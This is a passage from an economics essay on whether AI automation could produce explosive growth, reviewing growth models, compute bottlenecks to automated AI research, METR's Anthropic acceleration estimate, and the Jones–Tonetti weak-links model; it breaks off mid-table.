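To reach 30 percent growth with the same saving rate, output per unit of capital has to rise from 0.4 to 1.75. If it stays at 0.4, people have to save 87.5 percent of output. Moderate changes in both can also be enough. If output per unit of capital is 1 and people save 40 percent of output, growth is 35 percent.

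The 0.4 figure also comes from an economy in which people operate the machines. Nobody has measured what machines would produce without human labour, so *A* lies far from present data. It could be below 0.4 if robots are expensive to build, and well above 0.4 if they are cheap.

In the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, *A* rises steadily as technology improves. If *A* grows at a rate *x*, output grows at *x* + *sA* − δ, so the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. They call this a Type I growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their equation shows how long a Type I explosion can take to become noticeable. The table starts from *A* = 0.4 and keeps the saving rate *s* at 20 percent and the depreciation rate δ at 5 percent.

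| Yearly rise in output per unit of capital | Growth at first | Years until growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 145 |
| 3% | 6% | 46 |
| 5% | 8% | 26 |
| 10% | 13% | 11 |

If *A* grows at 1 percent a year, roughly the rate of US TFP growth in recent decades, an economy could automate everything tomorrow and not reach explosive growth until the 2170s. Explosive growth this century therefore requires *A* to start much higher or rise much faster. If machines also did the research, they could raise *A* themselves. In a signed evaluation of Aghion and colleagues' chapter for The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Trammell reads the chapter's equations as implying a Type II explosion whenever machines do all production and all research, however hard new ideas are to find. Trammell thought this could have been the headline result, and also found an error in one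 of the proofs, which Aghion and colleagues have since corrected.

The equation assumes that machines can build every part of other machines. Even if they can, they might remain poor at providing the services that people consume. Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which capital grows freely but consumer goods still need labour, with an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and labour. If capital earns a third of income in the consumer goods sector, 30 percent growth in capital gives 10 percent growth in consumption. They also examine the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and find little evidence so far that machines are taking over their own production.

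### What a digital worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from the price of computing how much machines could produce by themselves. In their model, investors can buy ordinary capital or digital workers, meaning AI systems that each do one person's work. The workers, human or digital, contribute 70 percent of output and ordinary capital 30 percent. Technology does not improve. If a digital worker costs *c* dollars, growth exceeds 30 percent when

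$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

To estimate the cost, they use a figure of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the human brain, or 3 × 10²² a year. In 2023, a dollar's worth of AI hardware could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. A digital worker would therefore cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as the brain, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. Many Western countries have saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

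Converting their condition into output per dollar of capital makes it comparable with the growth formula. Like their calculation, this table ignores depreciation.

| Cost of a digital worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 9% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 46% |
| $100,000 | 0.4 | 75% |
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 100% |

The growth forecast depends heavily on the assumed cost of a digital worker. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for the human brain. At the low end and the same hardware price, a digital worker costs $150,000, and growth reaches 30 percent only if people consume nothing. Cheaper hardware or better software would lower the cost, but robot bodies would add to it, since the $15,000 estimate covers only computing.

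Depreciation matters too, because computer chips become obsolete faster than buildings. If the whole capital stock lost 15 percent of its value each year, a digital worker costing $15,000 would require a saving rate of 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu find that construction delays, modeled by spreading the effect of each investment over several years, slightly lower growth, but the argument still holds.

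Other assumptions lead to growth rates between 3 and 30 percent. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, automation takes 20 years to complete and the economy then grows by 18 percent a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this scenario for one of its growth paths. With saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the growth formula gives 18 percent only if each unit of capital produces 1.15 units of output a year.

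Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a route to explosive growth that does not depend on the loop between output and machines. If machines take over most work within a few years, output rises quickly to a higher level. For example, a fivefold increase over six years averages 31 percent a year. Growth could then fall sharply, so a forecast of explosive growth needs to state how long that growth would last.

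### Would people save enough?

The saving rate is also uncertain, because full automation would change who receives income. If machines do all the work, all income goes to their owners. If each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, it also earns 0.4, compared with about 0.13 when a third of income goes to capital. This higher return rewards saving, but it also makes owners richer, so they can spend more now.

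A standard equation for this choice is

$$g = \frac{r-d}{\eta}$$

where *g* is the growth of consumption, *r* the return after depreciation, *d* the rate at which people discount the future, and η how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a low level now and a high one later. In the example, *r* is 35 percent. With *d* at 2 percent and η at two, a common value in such models, consumption grows by 16.5 percent a year and people save 54 percent of their income. With η at ten, growth is 3.3 percent and they save 21 percent. Identical machines can therefore produce very different growth rates, depending on how patient their owners are.

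Trammell and Korinek use this equation to show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop an acceleration, as long as *A* keeps growing at a steady rate and η does not rise without limit. The exception is a world in which people become so rich that they lose interest in consuming more. The Foundation for American Innovation expects roughly this outcome. Its example is the comedian Jay Leno, who owns far more cars than anyone could drive but still has only 24 hours in a day. We cannot easily tell from present behaviour whether people a hundred times richer would lose interest in consuming more.

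Seth Benzell, who wrote the other evaluation for The Unjournal, questioned Aghion and colleagues' assumption that the saving rate is constant. In Benzell's models, young people save part of their wages and spend the savings in retirement. Automation moves income from young workers to older owners of capital, who spend a larger share of it, so less is left to invest. In some cases, output is lower than it would have been without automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones replied that they agreed with all the points in both evaluations.

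The saving equation describes how one investor spreads consumption over time, so it does not address Benzell's argument. A young person with no wages and no inheritance cannot save anything, however high the return. The outcome would depend on bequests, taxes and who owns the machines. However, Trammell and Korinek cite a finding by Berg and colleagues that people living mainly on wages currently save less than people living mainly on capital income. Moving income from the first group to the second would then raise saving.

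In the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's model of automation, growth is 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

### Does the result rest on a knife-edge?

According to the Foundation for American Innovation's critique, explosive growth follows trivially from assuming constant returns to capital. Solow had called this assumption nonrobust because slightly different returns change the long-run result completely. In the equation *Y* = *AK*^*b*, returns are constant only when *b* is exactly 1. The critique compares digital workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose wages stay low because employers can always hire more of them.

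The comparison leaves out growth in inputs other than workers. Another worker in Qatar adds little if the number of buildings and machines stays the same, but in a fully automated economy buildings and machines would increase along with workers, so *b* could stay close to one.

The objection also matters more for growth over centuries than for growth over a decade or two. The following table starts from output of 1.75 per unit of capital, saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, with technology held constant.

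| Returns to capital (*b*) | Growth at first | After capital has grown tenfold | After capital has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 25% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 14% | 3% |

With *b* at 0.95, growth still runs at 19 percent when capital is a thousand times its initial size. Within that range, growth does not change sharply at the knife-edge. With *b* at 0.8, however, growth starts below 30 percent and slows quickly.

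Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate with *b* as low as 0.68 if machines also did the research, since better technology would offset the diminishing returns. Their calculation uses an estimate, based on past US data, of how much research improves technology. The Foundation for American Innovation expects this effect to shrink towards zero as ideas get harder to find, unless there is a major breakthrough.

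### Land and energy

The best reason to expect diminishing returns is that nobody can copy land, sunlight or ore deposits. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. Suppose land earns a constant 5 percent, which means an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. Long-run growth then equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. Full automation would raise capital's share from about 33 to 95 percent. With TFP growth of 1 percent a year, that would raise long-run growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year.

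The economy can take many decades to approach its long-run growth rate, though. With output starting at 0.4 per unit of capital, saving at 20 percent and depreciation at 5 percent, growth begins at 3.9 percent and takes about 86 years to reach 10 percent. A reader who sees "20 percent growth under full automation" in a summary of such a model should check how long the economy takes to reach that rate.

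If land is harder to replace, it can stop growth. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level, so growth at 30 percent a year could last at most 11 years. Studies often find that the elasticity for energy is well below one over short periods and higher over longer ones, when firms have time to redesign their equipment. Explosive growth would give them less time, so the short-run estimates may be more relevant to it than to ordinary growth.

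Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, and with enough energy they could extract metals from low-grade rock. At 2 percent annual growth, energy use would take about 430 years to increase 5,000-fold. At 30 percent, it would take about 32 years, and energy use would reach 1 percent of the sunlight in about 15. Energy use might grow more slowly than output, which would extend these periods. Even so, limits on resources that seem abundant today could end explosive growth within a generation, though that growth could transform the economy first.

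### Growth at the pace of computing power

Restrepo's model also assumes that machines can do all work, but it never produces infinite output. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

Here *Q* is the economy's total computing power and *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers. People's work is then worth only the computing power it saves. Because *Q* keeps growing and *H* does not, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

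That rate could be high. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. If computing power kept growing at that pace after full automation, output growth would be just below the threshold for explosive growth. In 2001, Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion with a model in which growth rises to roughly 40 percent a year, the rate at which computing capacity was then improving. The stock of Nvidia's AI chips has recently doubled every ten months, which is 130 percent a year.

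Such rates probably could not continue if computing became most of the economy. Information-processing equipment takes less than 2 percent of US output, so investors can expand it rapidly by moving money from elsewhere. Once it takes most investment, it can grow faster than output only if its price falls. Physical work would slow growth further because it also requires energy, and power plants have never multiplied as fast as chips. Restrepo treats *Q* as a combination of computing and energy where machines need both.

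Restrepo sets the growth of computing power outside the model, whereas Aghion and colleagues and Erdil and Besiroglu let output be reinvested in capital, so only the latter two models can generate runaway growth. If computing power grows at a fixed rate, extra output cannot speed it up, and Restrepo writes that an explosion would require "an exploding amount of compute". If output can buy more computing power, Restrepo's equation turns back into *Y* = *AK*, and growth again depends on saving, depreciation and the output of each machine. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows that growth would only partly follow computing power if some essential physical task could never be automated.

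The papers also differ in the strength of their claims. Trammell and Korinek call faster growth a robust result of automating production but give no probabilities. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Their own estimate is about 50 percent even after allowing for the chance that such AI never arrives, so they are considerably more confident than Davidson that it would lead to explosive growth.

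## Growth when machines do the research

Automating research could speed up growth even if adding more machines would not, because better technology raises the output of every machine. In a growth model, the size of this effect depends on the equation for how research produces ideas. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) traces economists' conflicting conclusions about AI and innovation to what they assume about this equation.

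### Ideas and researchers

Growth theorists usually write the idea production function as

$$\dot{A} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here *A* is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is its yearly gain, *R* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling research effort raises the yearly gain by 68 percent.

The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology raises the yearly gain by 41 percent, since researchers have better tools and more knowledge to build on. But the gain would have to double for technology to keep growing at the same percentage rate, so the growth rate falls by 29 percent. When φ is below one, economists say that ideas are getting harder to find.

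In that case, technology can grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing too. Its long-run growth rate is

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

where *n* is the growth rate of research effort. With λ at 1 and φ at −1, for example, 4 percent more researchers each year give technology growth of 2 percent. If the number of researchers then stopped rising, that growth rate would halve in 25 years. As long as only people can do research, growth therefore depends on finding ever more of them.

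The evidence for this view includes a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had to keep growing to sustain steady gains even in the production of individual goods. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that this finding does not settle the matter, because entrepreneurs may replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that still has room for improvement. A constant number of researchers could then sustain steady growth, even though each product takes more and more effort to improve.

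### Research that speeds itself up

If AI systems can do research, a company can increase its research effort by spending more output or computing power on it. Better technology raises output, which can fund more research, and better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If research effort rises in proportion to the level of technology, *A*, then the growth rate of technology is proportional to *A* raised to the power φ + λ − 1. Growth therefore speeds up over time when φ + λ is greater than one, which means that the added research effort raises the growth rate by more than the increasing difficulty of further progress lowers it.

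Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, who need 12 months to double the efficiency of their own software. The same chips can then run 2,000. The table compares the case where each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last with the case where it takes 2.5 times as much.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Months if the cost rises 1.5-fold | Months if the cost rises 2.5-fold |
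|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 2,000 | 9 | 15 |
| Third | 4,000 | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| Fourth | 8,000 | 5.1 | 23.4 |
| Fifth | 16,000 | 3.8 | 29.3 |

The break-even point is a twofold rise in the effort needed for each round, because the number of researchers also doubles each round. With a 1.5-fold rise, the waiting times shrink by a quarter each round and never total more than 48 months, however many rounds there are. The example therefore implies infinitely efficient software after four years. This is impossible, so some limit that the example omits would have to stop the process earlier. With a 2.5-fold rise, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls towards zero. If λ is 1, the two cases correspond to a φ of about 0.4 and −0.3, so a modest error in φ can change which case a model predicts.

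### Feedback between industries

Research in one field can also speed up research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links as an innovation network. In the model, progress feeds back through technology, as discoveries in one sector help researchers in others, and through the economy, as higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

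Progress in two fields can therefore accelerate when they feed each other, even if it would fade in either field alone. Suppose a 10 percent gain in software leads to a further 7 percent gain in software and a 4 percent gain in hardware, and a 10 percent gain in hardware leads to a further 7 percent in hardware and 4 percent in software. Software on its own would gain 10 percent, then 7, then 4.9, and soon hardly anything. But if both fields start with a gain of 10 percent, each gains 11 percent in the next round and 12.1 percent in the one after. An economist who measured only the returns within software would miss this acceleration.

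*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same four economists, expresses the condition in money. Growth explodes when a dollar spent on running AI returns more than a dollar of output. If it returns 80 cents and people spend all of that on more AI, the original dollar and all later rounds of spending add up to $5. If it returns $1.20, the first ten rounds add up to $26 and the total has no limit.

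Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress, and it produces infinite growth within six years. It assumes complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. The 5 percent is modest, but complete automation of software research is far from present data, so the six-year result is a scenario rather than a forecast. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over further tasks fast enough.

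### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, gives bottlenecks more weight. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises his 2025 argument that research consists of many steps, and that those that are hard to improve limit what AI can add to the production of ideas.

Suppose a drug project takes 80 days of analysis and 20 days of laboratory tests. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant analysis would make it only five times as fast, because the tests still take 20 days. A tenfold speed-up in the automated steps is therefore weak evidence of a tenfold speed-up in research.

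AI may also change which ideas researchers pursue. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which favours radical inventions. But it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond some level of automation, firms can therefore turn to safer, incremental work. Growth may still rise if inventions come often enough, or it may rise and then fall. They cite a study in which researchers who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. A forecaster who counted this as a tripling of research effort would probably overstate the gain.

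### Efficiency and capability

Copies of a weak researcher cannot always replace a strong one. The simplest models of AI research treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could do the work of any leading scientist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this implication by separating two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

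With a laboratory's chips and human staff held fixed, AI progress accelerates in the long run only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same computing power is spread across them, so the laboratory has no more AI labour than before.

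The strength of the human bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Suppose AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, AI labour is unlimited, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 20 percent. With an elasticity of zero, research output rises fivefold, as in the drug example. With an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, output rises 62-fold.

For each kind of progress, he estimates the return, which is the number of doublings that result from one doubling of cumulative research effort. If the return is above one, progress accelerates when it feeds back into research. He estimates the return for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research staff. The computing power needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading laboratories have been growing by a factor of about 2.4.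 This gives a return of 1.07, barely above one, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Counting only progress due to software, he gets a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The inference depends on whether the 96 test tasks represent AI research well, including its longest projects.

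When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their ranges, AI progress accelerated in 49 percent of 200,000 runs. He warns that this is not a probability, since the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The runs are more useful for identifying the decisive assumption, which is the speed of efficiency progress. AI progress accelerated in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. His sources disagree widely about this input. In one, the computing power needed for a fixed score fell 3.2-fold a year, which would give a return of about 1.4. In another, past efficiency gains that did not depend on also making models larger came to only 9 percent a year, which would give a return of about 0.1.

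The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may make an acceleration look too likely. It also treats AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only a gain in efficiency, which may make an acceleration look too unlikely.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

A laboratory with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whether this stops an acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and researchers' labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive software progress when AI can fully replace human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed. In the table, γ is the weight of computing power in research.

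| Elasticity | Condition for explosive progress | With λ = 0.8, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so yes |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.9, so no |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so no |

When the elasticity is below one, extra labour cannot raise research effort beyond a ceiling. Progress then accelerates only if φ is greater than one. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers would also produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

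They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the laboratories responded by increasing their computing power per employee. The size of that response gives an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes.

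However, leading models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment needs more computing power than it used to. In a second specification, Whitfill and Wu therefore count the experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

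If labour and the other input start with equal weight, a hundredfold increase in labour alone raises research effort about 35-fold when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, and not at all when it is zero.

The data are too weak to decide between the specifications. Laboratories do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always one third of what they use for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate avoids this problem but ignores the growing amount of computing power that a useful experiment requires.

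An evaluator should keep both specifications and report a separate forecast for each. Averaging the two estimates would give 1.24, which neither specification supports and which falls on the explosive side of the threshold. A forecaster who needs a single probability can weight the two forecasts and state the weights. More data of the same kind would help little unless they include actual spending on experiments. A better test would be to give comparable research teams different amounts of computing power and measure how much their progress differs. The results would still cover only the range tested, and a fully automated laboratory might have thousands of times as much labour per chip.

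### Research at Anthropic in 2026

Newer evidence comes from inside Anthropic, one of the four companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with 11 weeks of access to internal data estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They measured improvement with an index that combines scores on many tests. The measured ratio was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

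Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the tests give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check that attribution well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

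Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a rival explanation, but they explain an earlier acceleration better than this one because the first of them appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show faster progress, apparently because of these models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Models improve through better software and more computing power, so doubling the total through software alone requires software progress to run two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, the labour required rises with the square of that speed-up, to four to nine times as much. Ideas also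 run out faster at the higher pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up.

This matters for choosing between Whitfill and Wu's specifications. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort, and with an elasticity of zero, extra labour would add nothing. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, strong complementarity looks less likely, at least so far. The inference is weaker if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, or if AI helped them learn more from each experiment.

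A doubled pace does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier table's 2.5-fold case gets four times as many AI researchers at the start of the third doubling. That doubling takes 4.7 months instead of 18.8, but each later one still takes a quarter longer than the one before. To distinguish such a one-time jump from research that keeps speeding itself up, evaluators would need several measurements in a row, with steady growth in computing power. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year is short compared with the periods most growth forecasts cover.

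### From AI progress to economic growth

METR's index measures test scores, and no known formula converts them into economic output. A model can get better at tasks with clear answers without firms producing more, and its scores are weak evidence of how well it does messier work. The International Monetary Fund expected only ordinary world growth in 2026, the year of the acceleration at Anthropic.

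Faster progress in one industry also adds little to total growth while that industry is small. If an industry accounts for 2 percent of output and its productivity grows by an extra 20 percentage points a year, economy-wide growth rises by about 0.4 points. AI can have a much larger effect if other industries use it in production and in their own research. Better software could help design a drug or a battery, but people would still have to test the product and build the factory, unless machines could do those jobs too.

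## Growth when some tasks still need people

Machines have taken over tasks for centuries without removing the need for workers, and AI may continue that pattern for decades. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have made the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast an economy could grow while people are still needed. They measured how much automation contributed to past growth and then projected it forward. Growth in their model depends on weak links, which are essential tasks whose slow improvement holds back total output. Jones gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

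### Tasks as links in a chain

In the model of Jones and Tonetti, output requires many tasks, which they number from 0 to 1:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

The first equation is the CES formula with tasks in place of capital and labour. *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that the economy completes, αᵢ is the task's importance, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *Z* covers other sources of productivity. In the second equation, either machines or people can do a task. One machine completes ψₖᵢ units of it and one worker ψₗᵢ units, and firms use whichever is cheaper per unit.

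With σ below one, even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the other tasks limit it.

The March 2026 draft sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti argue that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour give an upper bound on σ. When wages rise, firms can automate another task, so capital and labour replace each other more easily than tasks do. They cite a survey that finds an average capital-labour elasticity of 0.3, and two other studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one would produce that pattern. But their data come from a December 2024 release, too early to show whether the recent spending on AI data centres has reversed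 the decline.

The estimates in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) have changed between versions. In February, they estimated that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's, and in March they lowered this to 3. Bayesian Investor's blog critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites an elasticity of 0.2 from the version available in July. The NBER released the paper as a working paper in November. The March estimates are therefore more useful for seeing how the results respond to each input than as final values.

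### What partial automation can add

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would then rise by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they estimate makes up a third. The table also includes two larger shares.

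| Share automated without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Two thirds | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 19 percent if σ is 0.3 (the figure is 18 in the March draft), by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 238 percent if σ is 0.75. A 19 percent gain equals about nine years of growth at 2 percent. An economist can therefore expect AI to have unlimited intellectual ability and still predict a modest effect on GDP if physical work doesn't change.

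The formula holds the other two thirds of the economy fixed, so it leaves out office workers who lose their jobs to AI and look for other work. If they doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks and did those tasks as well as the present staff, output would rise by 48 percent with σ at 0.3, and would double with σ at 0.5. Retraining takes years and many people would be worse at their new jobs, so the true gain probably lies between the formula's result and these higher figures.

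Weak links also make failures reduce output more than successes raise it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two results from Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making these tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68 percent at first. The second figure matches an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. At 0.3, output would fall by 39 percent, and at 0.5 by 8 percent. The direction of the asymmetry depends on the assumptions, although Neely writes that it does not. With an elasticity of one, the gain and the loss are both about 2.3 percent. Jones concludes that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring forward its dangers, since an attacker has to break only one link, such as the financial system.

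### Seventy years of automation

To estimate how much of past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No statistical office collects such data, so they used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI system that gathers and summarises sources. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed decades ago and that people could in principle do. It then rated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the ratings.

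Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They call the measurement "heroic". Their draft gives no margin of error, though they plan to repeat the ratings to get one. In the printed instructions for rating the car industry, the question is still about the fraction of farms that had automated a task.

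They then split TFP growth into two parts:

$$\text{TFP growth} = b + s_K \times \text{gap}$$

Here *b* is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources, and *s*ₖ is capital's share of income. The gap is how many percentage points faster machines improve each year than people do. The automation rate determines how TFP growth divides between the two parts. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce has fewer to do, so each remaining task gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year. In the data it rose by only 2.3 percent, which leaves *b* at about −0.1 percent. Almost all of the 1.2 percent TFP growth must then have come from machines, and the gap is at least 3.6 points.

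These are bounds because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Automation contributed nothing to growth by one definition, which counts only what a firm saves at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine. Firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The benefit comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker it replaced. If it improves 3.6 percent a year faster, it is about twice as good relative to the worker after 20 years.

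Jones and Tonetti therefore ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that hardly any income went to capital, and making them even cheaper would have had little effect. Agriculture would have lost 28 percent. If machines had instead stopped taking over tasks in 1987, the loss would have been 20 percent in the computer industry and 50 percent in retail trade.

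The 87 percent figure amounts to one percentage point of growth a year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes around half of economic growth to automation. The two figures may be compatible, since one percentage point is about half of the yearly growth in US output per person.

The result is sensitive to both of the inputs that Jones and Tonetti vary. The loss is at least 57 percent when σ is 0.1 and at least 134 percent when σ is 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen. Halving the measured automation rate has a larger effect, raising the upper bound on *b* from −0.1 to 1.1 percent and cutting the lower bound on the gap from 3.6 points to 0.1. People and other sources could then account for nearly all TFP growth. The draft does not report the lost growth for this case, but with a gap of 0.1 points and a capital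 share of about a third, the lower bound on the loss would be only a few percent.

Halving the rate only requires machines to do 64 percent of tasks today instead of 81 percent, with the 1950 figure unchanged. The AI system's ratings come without a reported margin of error, so nobody can say whether they are precise enough to rule out the lower figure. The automation rate is therefore a decisive assumption for the historical result, and other researchers could check it by rating the same lists of tasks.

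### Two projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti combine the task model with research. New ideas raise machines' productivity much more than people's, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. The pace of automation therefore depends on research and can speed up, whereas *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an earlier chapter that Jones co-wrote, took that pace as given.

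The model has two calibrations. One uses the gap between machines and people in private business as a whole, and the other applies the computer industry's gap to the entire economy.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
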